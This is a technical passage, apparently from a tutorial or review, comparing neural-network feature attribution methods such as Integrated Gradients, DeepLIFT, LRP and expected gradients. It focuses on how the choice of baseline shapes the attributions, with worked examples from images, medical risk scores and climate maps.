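With the baseline (1, 0), the workshop already has its frame, so the attributions measure what the wheels added. Only x2 differs from the baseline, so any method that satisfies both completeness and the missingness rule must give (0, 1). In IG, the gradient for the wheels is 1 over the first third of the path, until there is one pair, and 0 after that, so their attribution is 3·⅓ = 1. Under Rescale, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −2 and its output from 1 to 0, which gives s = ⅓ and the same result. Changing the baseline has moved all the credit under IG and Rescale from the frame to the wheels, although the network and the input are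 unchanged.

The baseline (3, 1) is a workshop with three frames and one pair of wheels. It also makes one bicycle, so the attributions for losing two frames and gaining two pairs of wheels must add up to 0. IG's path passes through (2, 2), where the output is 2. Wheels are scarce in the first half of the path, where adding one pair raises the output by 1, and frames are scarce in the second half, where losing one lowers it by 1. For Rescale, the ReLU's input falls from 2 to −2 and its output from 2 to 0, so s = ½ and the contributions are −2·½ = −1 for frames and 2·½ = 1 for wheels. RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale here because both changes lower the ReLU's input, so there are no opposing effects to separate.

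Each input's contribution again depends on the order of the changes. Removing the frames first leaves the output at 1, and adding the wheels afterwards doesn't change it. Adding the wheels first raises the output to 3, and removing the frames then lowers it back to 1. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, −1 for the frames and 1 for the wheels.

This agreement is partly due to the symmetry of the example. With a baseline of (3, 0), IG and both DeepLIFT rules give (−0.8, 1.8), while the Shapley value gives (−1, 2).

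### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score backwards through the network layer by layer, has no baseline for the user to choose. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 and call the amounts it passes back relevance. Under the basic rule, called ε-LRP, unit i receives from each unit j above it

relevance of j · w_ji x_i / (Σ_k w_jk x_k + b_j)

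where w_ji is the weight from i to j and b_j is the constant, or bias, of unit j. A tiny number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. In the bicycle network, the output of 1 is the sum of 1 from x1 and 0 from the ReLU, so LRP gives (1, 0).

### One formula

Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP and DeepLIFT, which look like special procedures, are ordinary backpropagation with a different slope at each nonlinearity. If a function g replaces the slopes in the chain rule for a score S, the result is a modified gradient, ∂ᵍS/∂x_i, and the attribution is

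(x_i − x′_i) · ∂ᵍS/∂x_i

Here x′ is the baseline. For a nonlinearity f with input z, and with z′ as the value of z at the baseline, the methods differ as follows:

| Method | Difference from baseline | Slope at each nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | x_i − 0 | f′(z) |
| ε-LRP | x_i − 0 | f(z)/z |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | x_i − x′_i | (f(z) − f(z′))/(z − z′) |
| Integrated Gradients | x_i − x′_i | f′(z), with the whole gradient averaged along the path |

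The formula also makes the methods easy to program. A few lines of code can replace the slope of the activation function, and the software's normal backward pass handles the remaining computation. RevealCancel can't be implemented this way because it needs separate slopes for positive and negative terms.

Several methods turn out to be the same under certain conditions:

- In a linear model, every slope is 1 and all four methods agree if they share a baseline of zero.
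- If all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP equals input times gradient, because ReLU(z)/z is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, exactly like the slope.
- If the network has no biases and every nonlinearity maps 0 to 0, ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a baseline of zero, because every unit is then 0 at the baseline.
- In a ReLU network without biases, IG with a baseline of zero joins them, because scaling the input up from zero switches no unit on or off and the gradient stays constant.

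Sarpong and Commey also require a network without biases for the second equivalence. That condition is necessary for versions of LRP that leave the bias out of the denominator. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) adds that input times gradient is IG with a single step, which holds when the baseline is zero and the gradient is evaluated at the input.

The bicycle network has only ReLUs and no biases, so IG, Rescale, LRP and input times gradient all give (1, 0) in the first column. LRP can be badly wrong in networks that don't meet these conditions. A sigmoid returns about 0.5 when its input is 0.01, so LRP assigns it a slope of about 50 (0.5/0.01), although a sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrated the attribution on a few features.

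DeepLIFT and IG are less closely connected. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the average slope of each nonlinearity between its baseline input and its actual input. In a network with only one layer of nonlinearities, the input to each nonlinearity changes at a constant rate along IG's straight path, so the two methods agree for every baseline. With more layers, Rescale multiplies the average slopes, while IG averages the products of the slopes along the path, and the results generally differ.

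### Two networks for one function

The two equivalent networks from the previous section, for which Rescale gives different attributions, illustrate this difference:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the ReLU on x2 has a slope of 1 in both networks, and Rescale assigns the others these slopes:

| Network | Unit | Input, from baseline to actual | Output | Slope |
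|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | ReLU on x1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| f | Outer ReLU | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | ½ |
| g | ReLU on x1 − 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ⅔ |
| g | Outer ReLU | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

For f, the contributions are 3·1·½ = 1.5 and −1·1·½ = −0.5. For g, they are 3·⅔·1 = 2 and −1·1·1 = −1.

IG gave (1.5, −0.5) for both. In g, the input to the outer ReLU falls from 0 to −⅓ a third of the way along the path and returns to 0 at the halfway point, so the unit is off for the first half. Rescale compares only the input's values at the two ends of the path, 0 and 1, and so treats the unit as if it had been on throughout.

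Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. These figures match a version of LRP that leaves out the bias. The rule above, with the bias in the denominator, gives (3, −1) for both, the same as input times gradient, and assigns the remaining −1 to the bias. So only the version without the bias fails here, and the other avoids the failure by giving up completeness over the features.

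Sundararajan and colleagues object that training could end at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and that the explanation shouldn't depend on which. How often this matters in practice is less clear. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, compared two ways of computing the maximum of two positive numbers. One was a built-in max-pooling operation, and the other was

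½[ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1 + x2)]

Their software gave the same attributions for both with every gradient-based method they tested, but they still warn that LRP and DeepLIFT are not implementation invariant.

With a baseline of zero, the agreement is expected, because the ReLU version has no biases and Rescale reduces to input times gradient. It does not hold with another baseline. At (3, 1) with a baseline of (1, 3), Rescale gives (1, −1) for the ReLU version, which correctly adds up to 0. For max-pooling, the software keeps the ordinary gradient, (1, 0), and multiplies it by the differences, 2 and −2. The result is (2, 0), which adds up to 2 instead of 0.

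*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives a more dramatic example with VGG19, an image network, and another LRP rule, which passes relevance only to units that contribute positively. The experiment used networks in which parts of the image had no connection to the output, then added two units that received signals from those parts and cancelled each other, leaving the output unchanged. Because the rule counted the positive contribution but not the negative one, nearly all the attribution moved to parts of the image that could not affect the prediction. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a pair of units, but the example shows that an attribution map can differ greatly from the function it is meant to explain.

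### Products

DeepLIFT's original rules cover weighted sums and functions of a single input. When a network multiplies two signals, the modified gradient still produces numbers, but they need not add up. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2). At (3, 1) the two factors are 2 and 1, so the output is 2, and with a baseline of (0, 0) the attributions should also add up to 2:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Total |
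|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale, with the ordinary gradient of the product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Rescale assigns the first ReLU a slope of ⅔ and the second a slope of 1. The ordinary gradient of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so x1 gets 3·⅔·1 = 2 and x2 gets 1·1·2 = 2. Each factor gets credit for the whole product, as if the other factor had been at its final value from the start.

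IG averages the gradients over the path. Both gradients are zero until x1 reaches 1, because the first factor is zero. After that, the gradient at each point is x2 for x1 and x1 − 1 for x2. The averages over the whole path are 4/9 and 2/3, and multiplying them by 3 and 1 gives attributions of 4/3 and 2/3.

A different rule for products can restore completeness. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, extend DeepLIFT to image networks that constantly multiply signals computed from the input. If a and b are the factors, a⁰ and b⁰ their baseline values and Δ the change in each, the contributions to the product are

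- for a: b⁰·Δa + ½·Δa·Δb
- for b: a⁰·Δb + ½·Δa·Δb

Each factor gets its Shapley value for the product, which is the effect of changing that factor alone plus half of the effect that requires changing both. In the example, each factor gets ½·2·1 = 1. The attributions (1, 1) are complete, but they differ from IG's.

With three factors, the attributions depend on how the product is grouped. If a, b and c all rise from 0 to 1, computing the product as (ab)c and applying the rule twice gives ¼ each to a and b and ½ to c. Kakati and Puhan use a symmetric rule that gives each factor ⅓, the average over the three possible groupings. In their tests, the attributions added up to the change in the logit to within floating-point precision. They caution that the explanation of the whole network is not a Shapley value, and that exact totals do not show what would happen if someone altered part of the network.

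Products are common in current models because a transformer's attention layers multiply signals that all depend on the input. In its comparison of methods, *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies DeepLIFT's Rescale rule only to convolutional networks. For transformers, it includes AttnLRP, a form of LRP with its own treatment of the attention product.

### Sensitivity-n

Completeness concerns only the sum of the attributions over all the features. Ancona and colleagues propose a broader property, Sensitivity-n, which holds if the attributions of every group of n features add up to the drop in the output from setting that group to zero. When n is the number of features, this is completeness with a baseline of zero. When n = 1, each attribution is the one given by occlusion, which removes one feature at a time.

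In the bicycle example, no list of scores can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. Removing the frame means one fewer bicycle, and so does removing the wheels, so n = 1 requires the attributions (1, 1). Removing both also means only one fewer bicycle, so n = 2 requires the attributions to sum to 1, not 2. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

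They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each input and value of n, they drew 100 random groups of n features and computed the correlation between the sum of a group's attributions and the change in the output when they removed the group. They averaged the correlation over 1,000 inputs and repeated this for values of n up to about 80% of the features. They tested two kinds of network on MNIST digits, each with four activation functions. They also tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs, the larger Inception V3 on ImageNet photographs, and two networks that judge whether film reviews are positive.

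DeepLIFT's Rescale rule closely tracked IG on most of these tasks, especially with simple models, and it needs far less computation. It failed on one of the two review networks, an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and uses multiplications to control what it remembers. The other review network was shallow and had no such multiplications. All the methods agreed on it and had almost the maximum correlation for nearly every n, which suggests that this network simply added up evidence from separate words. Both networks had an accuracy of 87.3%, so model quality doesn't explain why DeepLIFT failed only on the LSTM.

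Occlusion was the best method for small groups, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew, because pixels that matter little alone can matter more together. For a handwritten 0, for example, IG gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, while occlusion did not. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in order of their scores, the occlusion ordering changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the IG ordering had the larger effect. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.

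The experiment compares ways of dividing up a change in output, but it doesn't test the choice of zero as the baseline. Ancona and colleagues scaled their images from −1 to 1, so removing a pixel by setting it to zero made it mid-grey, even on the digits, whose background was −1. A method that used the background as its baseline could score worse only because its baseline differed from the value given to removed pixels.

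More recent evidence on text is less favourable to DeepLIFT. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared it with IG on four collections of texts, measuring how the prediction changed after removing the highest-scoring words and after keeping only those words. DeepLIFT did worse than IG on both measures in all four collections, though it took about a tenth of the computation.

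## Photographs of dark objects and the colour of the baseline

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels an attribution of 0, however steep the gradient is, because their difference from the baseline is 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, which is mostly black. Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, recognised the whale correctly and with high confidence, but its black parts receive no attribution.

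The missingness rule requires this zero attribution, even though the black on a killer whale is part of what makes the animal recognisable, not missing information.

IG with a black baseline can miss a feature that the network relies on heavily. Sturmfels and colleagues modified MNIST by setting the brightness of a patch in the top left corner of each image according to the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the patch confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. In an image of a 0 the patch is black, so IG with a black baseline must give it zero attribution.

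These zeros can also distort comparisons between maps. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks with random weights produce explanations much like those of trained networks, which would mean that the maps reveal little about what a network has learned. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, trace the finding to an analysis that ignored the signs of the attributions and, for IG, included pixels whose attribution is zero because of the baseline. Two IG maps of a digit on a black background agree on the whole background, whatever the networks compute.

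Black remains a common choice. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains image networks through the concepts they detect, still uses a uniformly black baseline for IG.

### What each baseline assumes

Suppose a linear detector scores a killer whale by taking the brightness of the white patch behind its eye and subtracting that of its back. In one photograph the patch has a brightness of 0.9 and the back 0, so the score is 0.9. The contributions depend on the baseline as follows:

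| Baseline | Back | Eye patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| White | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Farthest image | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Blurred copy (back 0.05, patch 0.4) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Uniform noise, averaged | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Gaussian noise around the photograph, averaged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other photographs, averaged (mean brightness 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

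Any other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. With a white baseline, the whale's dark back gets full credit, but its white eye patch seems to count slightly against the whale classification. In an interactive figure by Sturmfels and colleagues, readers can pick any colour in a photograph as the baseline and see pixels of that colour lose their credit.

The farthest image replaces every colour value with 0 or 1, whichever is farther away, so no pixel can equal its baseline. However, it contains a lot of information about the photograph, and Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, points out that the outlines of objects remain visible. The total of 1.9 in the table is measured against a whale with a white back and a black eye patch. Two neighbouring pixels with brightnesses of 0.49 and 0.51 also get the baselines 1 and 0, although they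 look the same.

Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline represents missing information as a loss of fine detail, which matches how people imagine not seeing something clearly. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so the inside of a large black back gets almost no attribution, while edges and textures get most of it. The user also has to choose how much to blur the image.

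*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) builds its baseline from a blurred copy of the photograph. It forces every pixel to differ from the photograph by at least a set amount, and adjusts the baseline to bring the network's output close to the output for the photograph. The method therefore no longer ignores pixels of one particular colour, but if the two outputs are nearly equal, completeness requires the attributions to add up to nearly zero.

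A uniform noise baseline gives each pixel a random value, as if we knew only the valid range. With a single noise image, the attribution misses pixels whose values happen to be close to the baseline. For example, a grey pixel with a brightness of 0.5 has a 10% chance of getting a baseline within 0.05 of its own value. Averaging the attributions over many noise images removes these random gaps, but none of the images resembles a photograph.

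Gaussian noise centred on the photograph assumes that we know each pixel approximately. By completeness, the contributions add up to the score of the photograph minus the average score of its noisy copies. They therefore explain what separates the photograph from slightly spoiled versions of itself, which is an odd thing to want to know about a whale. In the linear detector the positive and negative noise cancels, and every pixel gets zero. (This ignores the limits of the valid range, which would push the average baseline of a black pixel slightly above 0.)

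Using photographs from the training data as baselines assumes that a missing pixel could have had any of the values found in real images. Each baseline is then realistic, although the mixtures of baseline and input along the path may not be. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean of the data can be very atypical even if it lies close to real examples. For example, the average of thousands of photographs is a brownish haze.

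An analyst can also choose a baseline for its content, such as a photograph of a dolphin. The attributions then explain why the input image scored higher for "killer whale" than the dolphin photograph did. This question is narrower and has a clearer answer.

### Expected gradients

Averaging IG over baselines from a distribution D gives expected gradients:

φ_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

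Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced the method, usually with the training data as D. To estimate the average, one

1. draws a training photograph x′ and a random number α,
2. mixes the two images, with a share α of the photograph being explained and 1 − α of x′,
3. runs a backward pass and multiplies each pixel's gradient by x_i − x′_i,
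4. repeats this k times and averages the results.

Sturmfels and colleagues used k = 500, so each expected gradients map took 500 backward passes, the same number as their ordinary IG maps. Running IG with 500 steps against each of 500 photographs would have taken 250,000 passes. However, the expected gradients estimate varies with both the random baselines and the random positions on the path. With the same number of samples, expected gradients satisfied completeness less closely than IG did.

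Erion and colleagues had another reason for writing the method as an average. They used attributions during training to push networks towards explanations with desired properties, and a rough estimate from each small batch of data was enough for this.

They overstate the method's advantage when they say that it eliminates a choice that IG requires, because the user still has to choose the distribution, as three of them concede in the 2020 article. Some of the blindness also remains. In a linear model, expected gradients gives the same result as IG against the average image, so a pixel of average brightness receives no attribution. The method works well on a killer whale because black is far from average, but it might work less well on a grey seal. On the digits with the planted patch, expected gradients did highlight the corner. Training photographs and uniform noise also beat most other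 baselines in the article's pixel-removal tests, though its authors doubt that such tests can settle which baseline is best.

With Gaussian noise as the baseline, the formula begins to resemble SmoothGrad. If x′ = x + ε, where ε is the noise, the quantities to average are

- expected gradients: −ε_i · ∂f/∂x_i (x + (1 − α)ε)
- SmoothGrad times input: (x_i + ε_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x + ε)

The article omits the minus sign, which doesn't affect its maps because they show absolute values. Sturmfels and colleagues call the two methods quite similar. They suggest that SmoothGrad's maps look smooth because independent noise breaks the link between neighbouring pixels, so the network can't rely on a single pixel from a group of similar ones. But the formulas are less alike than they look. In a linear model, the first average is zero, while the second is the pixel's value times its weight, the same as plain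 input times gradient.

### Adding a constant to every pixel

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether an irrelevant change to the data changes an explanation. They took a network for MNIST digits with brightness coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and made a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases of the first layer to cancel the shift:

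new bias = old bias − w·m, where w holds the unit's weights and m is the shift

All later layers then receive the same numbers as before. Both networks give the same prediction for every digit and have the same accuracy, 98.3%. For a unit with one input, a weight of 2 and a bias of 1, the calculation is as follows:

| | Coded from 0 to 1 | Coded from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.8 | −0.2 |
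| Bias | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted sum plus bias | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| IG, baseline 0 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| IG, black baseline | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The experiment showed the same pattern. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks, while input times gradient, IG with a zero baseline and layer-wise relevance propagation produced different ones. IG also produced identical maps when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, because that value shifts along with the digits. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

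Kindermans and colleagues conclude that attribution methods should satisfy a new axiom, input invariance, and that several fail it. Tan replies that the comparison is unfair because it shifted the inputs but left the baseline at zero. When Tan shifted the baseline by the same amount, IG gave the same map as before. This reply seems right. After the shift, 0 stands for white, so the experiment compared a black baseline with a white one and found that they give different maps.

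The black baseline fails too if the shift varies across the image. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint checkerboard to every digit and cancelled it in the biases, and the checkerboard appeared in the IG maps. They then worked backwards from a drawing of a cat. To make input times gradient equal a chosen picture ŝ for a particular digit x, the shift has to be

m = ŝ / (gradient at x) − x

They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from input times gradient, IG with both baselines and layer-wise relevance propagation. Only PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it calculates its reference point from how the training data vary, and adding a fixed image to all the data doesn't change that.

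Tan reports that moving the baseline doesn't restore the map when the shift is uneven. This can't be true in general for a fully connected network. If the new biases cancel the shift for the photograph, they also cancel it for the moved baseline and for every mixture of the two, so the gradients stay the same and something else in Tan's test must have differed.

The cat example still shows that whoever controls the preprocessing and the first layer can plant a false explanation without changing any predictions. A person would notice a cat on a handwritten digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that nobody could spot a similar manipulation by eye in audio or text.

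The same mistake can happen by accident, because ordinary preprocessing shifts the pixels too. Tan's MNIST images run from −0.42 for black to 2.82 for white, so an all-zero image is a dark grey, 13% of the way from black to white. For ImageNet photographs, the usual preprocessing subtracts 0.485 from the red values, 0.456 from the green and 0.406 from the blue, so zero becomes a medium grey. Anyone who wants a black baseline has to put a black image through the same preprocessing as the photograph.

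### A neutral prediction instead of a neutral image

Most baselines look uninformative to people, but a network may read them differently. Tan gives the example of a classifier that tells black images from white ones, for which a black image is as informative as an image can be. Tan's alternative is the image for which the network's prediction is most uncertain:

baseline = the x that maximises H(p(x)), where H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

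H is the entropy of the network's class probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Each network needs only one run of gradient ascent to find an image that maximises H, and that image can then be the baseline for every photograph.

Tan tested the idea on small artificial tables in which only some features determined the label, so the correct attributions were known. Among baselines that gave every feature the same value, those with the highest entropy produced IG attributions closest to the correct ones. For MNIST, where the correct map is unknown, Tan combined 17 attribution methods into a substitute. The best constant baseline was near the point of maximum entropy, and it moved in the same direction when that point was far from zero. This could explain why a zero baseline often works, since the entropy peaks near zero for some networks. The new baseline also did well in Tan's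 pixel-removal tests, but these tests used the same baseline to replace the removed pixels.

However, high entropy doesn't guarantee an absence of evidence. A two-class network may assign equal probabilities to cat and dog when a photograph shows both. Many different images can also produce that prediction, and the definition doesn't determine which one to use as the baseline.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, go further and specify only the target prediction, a probability of 1/1,000 for each ImageNet class. The method starts at the photograph and alters it in small steps to move the prediction towards this target. It then adds up the gradients along the image's path.

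To plan the path, FRInGe takes the square root of each probability. The squares of these roots add up to 1, so every prediction becomes a point on a sphere, where distance measures how distinguishable two predictions are. The path follows the shortest arc from the prediction to the target. For a two-class prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and a target of (0.5, 0.5), the halfway point is about (0.72, 0.28) rather than (0.7, 0.3).

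The user no longer picks the baseline image directly, but it still depends on several settings, including limits on the size of each step and penalties that keep the image smooth. The procedure may also stop before the prediction becomes uniform, and completeness holds only for the image it actually reached.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks. FRInGe did best on five of them in a test of whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the network's confidence as pixels reappear. In tests that considered only how the attributions rank the pixels, Blur IG did best among the existing methods. Blur IG, introduced in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020), starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. The tests also used blurring to remove pixels, which Martino and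 Tschiatschek consider a plausible reason for Blur IG's lead.

### Different paths from the same baseline

Much recent work keeps the same baseline but changes the path, or weights some parts of the path more than others. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several such methods, along with others that optimise the baseline. Changing the path can reduce noise, but it may not reduce the dependence on the baseline.

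*Guided Integrated Gradients* traces much of the noise in IG maps to steep gradients at irrelevant pixels along the straight line. Its method starts at the baseline and computes the gradient at every step. Of the pixels that haven't reached their final value, it changes only the 10% with the smallest gradients. Because each step depends on the one before, the steps for one photograph can't run in parallel. To keep the path close to the straight line, the user can add anchors, which are points on that line that the path must pass through.

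A black pixel already has its final value at the start of a path from a black baseline. Guided IG never moves it, so it gets no credit, exactly as in ordinary IG. The paper nevertheless says that the method performs well whatever the baseline. It measured how well the maps separate pixels inside regions marked by people from those outside, with 1 as a perfect score and 0.5 as chance:

| Images | Method | Black | Black and white, averaged | Two random images, averaged |
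|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | IG | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet | Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| ImageNet | Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.704 |
| Retinas | IG | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Retinas | Guided IG | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Retinas | Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

The claim holds for the ImageNet photographs. On the retinal photographs, Guided IG without anchors did no better than chance when the baselines were random, and Guided IG depended on the baseline more than IG did, with or without anchors.

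Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average IG over many baselines that all lie on the straight line between the original baseline and the photograph. They prove that this is the same as running IG once with a weight on each gradient. If the baselines are spread evenly, the weight is α, the position on the path:

φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

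The method therefore takes no more computation than IG and gives little weight to the gradients near the baseline. But it still multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so black pixels get zero attribution when the baseline is black. The attributions now add up to the score of the photograph minus the average score along the path.

Kamalov and colleagues also prove that, with the weights, random noise in the gradients causes only a third as much variance in the attributions, and they confirm this on three functions of three variables. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the weights also shrink the attributions. If the gradient is constant, every attribution halves, but the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its original value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attribution.

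Saturation makes this worse. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, IG gives the correct contribution of 1. The path-sampled version gives 0.25, because it puts the least weight on the part of the path where the output rises.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains the most informative comparison of baselines. Its method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the photograph and the baseline into a sum of simple patterns. The largest patterns usually contain the broad shapes, and the smallest contain fine texture and noise. The path from the baseline to the photograph adds the largest patterns first, so the whale's outline appears before the ripples on the water.

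Such a path can give a black pixel a nonzero attribution even against a black baseline. Take an image of two by two pixels in which three are white (1) and the bottom right one is black (0). The largest pattern alone gives that corner a brightness of 0.45, and adding the second pattern brings it back to 0. If the gradient differs between the rise and the fall, the corner gets a nonzero attribution, which breaks the rule that a feature equal to its baseline gets zero. A linear detector has a constant gradient, so it would still give the corner zero. A nonzero attribution may be welcome for a dark object, but its size depends on how the patterns overlap and has no simple meaning.

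Kim and colleagues measure the quality of an attribution map by its DiffID, which is its insertion score minus its deletion score. For the insertion score, they reveal the pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and track the network's confidence in the class. For the deletion score, they remove pixels in the same order. A good map makes confidence rise quickly as pixels are revealed and fall quickly as they are removed, so a higher DiffID is better. In their main test, on ImageNet with the ResNet18 network, Spectral IG scored 0.380 for insertion and 0.038 for deletion, a DiffID of 0.342.

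They then repeated the comparison on 500 photographs with three baselines:

| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Kim and colleagues present the small range as evidence that Spectral IG is robust to the choice of baseline, which is fair for this network and this measure. But much of Spectral IG's advantage over IG in the table comes from giving IG a poor baseline. Replacing the zero image with a blurred copy nearly doubles IG's score and brings it within 0.01 of Spectral IG with the same baseline. With the mean colour as the baseline, Guided IG scores slightly higher than both.

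It isn't entirely clear which baseline colour performed so badly. The paper describes its default baseline both as a black image and as a tensor of zeros, which are the same only if preprocessing keeps black at zero.

Spectral IG took about 1.2 seconds per photograph, 16% longer than IG. Kim and colleagues list Spectral IG's reliance on a fixed baseline as a limitation. The order of the patterns helps only where large patterns correspond to visible shapes. In a small trial on text, Spectral IG performed nearly as well as IG only with a setting that makes their paths nearly identical.

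## Medical, climate and physics measurements where zero is not neutral

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses the example of a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar of zero, which would be fatal. If Integrated Gradients (IG) explains the patient's predicted risk against an all-zero baseline, blood sugar still gets an attribution of zero, because its value equals the baseline.

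The attributions can be even more misleading for a patient whose blood sugar is low but survivable. Suppose a network scores risk from blood sugar g, in milligrams per decilitre, and systolic blood pressure p, in millimetres of mercury:

risk = 2·ReLU(70 − g) + 0.5·ReLU(g − 100) + 0.5·ReLU(p − 120)

The numbers are invented, but the shape is realistic. Risk climbs steeply as blood sugar falls below 70, and more gently as it rises above 100 or as pressure rises above 120. A patient with a blood sugar of 50 and a pressure of 126 has a risk of 40 + 0 + 3 = 43. Each term involves only one feature, so IG and the Shapley value agree, and each feature's attribution is the change in its own terms:

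| Baseline | Sugar, pressure | Risk at baseline | Attribution of sugar | Attribution of pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0, 0 | 140 | −100 | 3 | −97 |
| Population mean | 110, 130 | 10 | 35 | −2 | 33 |
| Healthy values | 90, 115 | 0 | 40 | 3 | 43 |

With the zero baseline, the patient's dangerously low blood sugar seems to reduce the risk by 100 points, because some sugar is safer than none. With the population mean as the baseline, the patient's slightly raised blood pressure seems to reduce the risk, because the population average is higher. Only the healthy baseline gives both measurements a positive attribution.

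Like the path from a black image, the path from zero passes through inputs unlike the training data. Its midpoint is a patient with a blood sugar of 25 and a blood pressure of 63. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological".

Programmers often standardise measurements before training by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An all-zero input then represents the average patient, so a "zero baseline" in a paper can mean either of the first two rows of the table.

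### One temperature map, four baselines

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, explained a single climate prediction relative to four baselines. Their data came from 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100, all run with one climate model. A small network received a temperature map with 10,512 grid points, showing one year of one simulation, and predicted that year's global mean temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. Natural fluctuations such as El Niño largely cancel in that average, so the network had to pick out the long-term warming. Its average error on ten simulations kept for testing was 0.068°C.

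For a map of the year 2022, the network's output was 15.4°C. The IG attributions were as follows:

| Baseline map | Output at baseline | Total to explain | Where the attributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
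| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Mamalakis and colleagues treat each baseline as a different scientific question. With a zero map as the baseline, they ask why the Earth is not at freezing point, and the answer is mostly the heat of the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 map, they ask what has changed since the nineteenth century, and the Himalayas matter much more to the answer than they do with the zero map, where they matter little.

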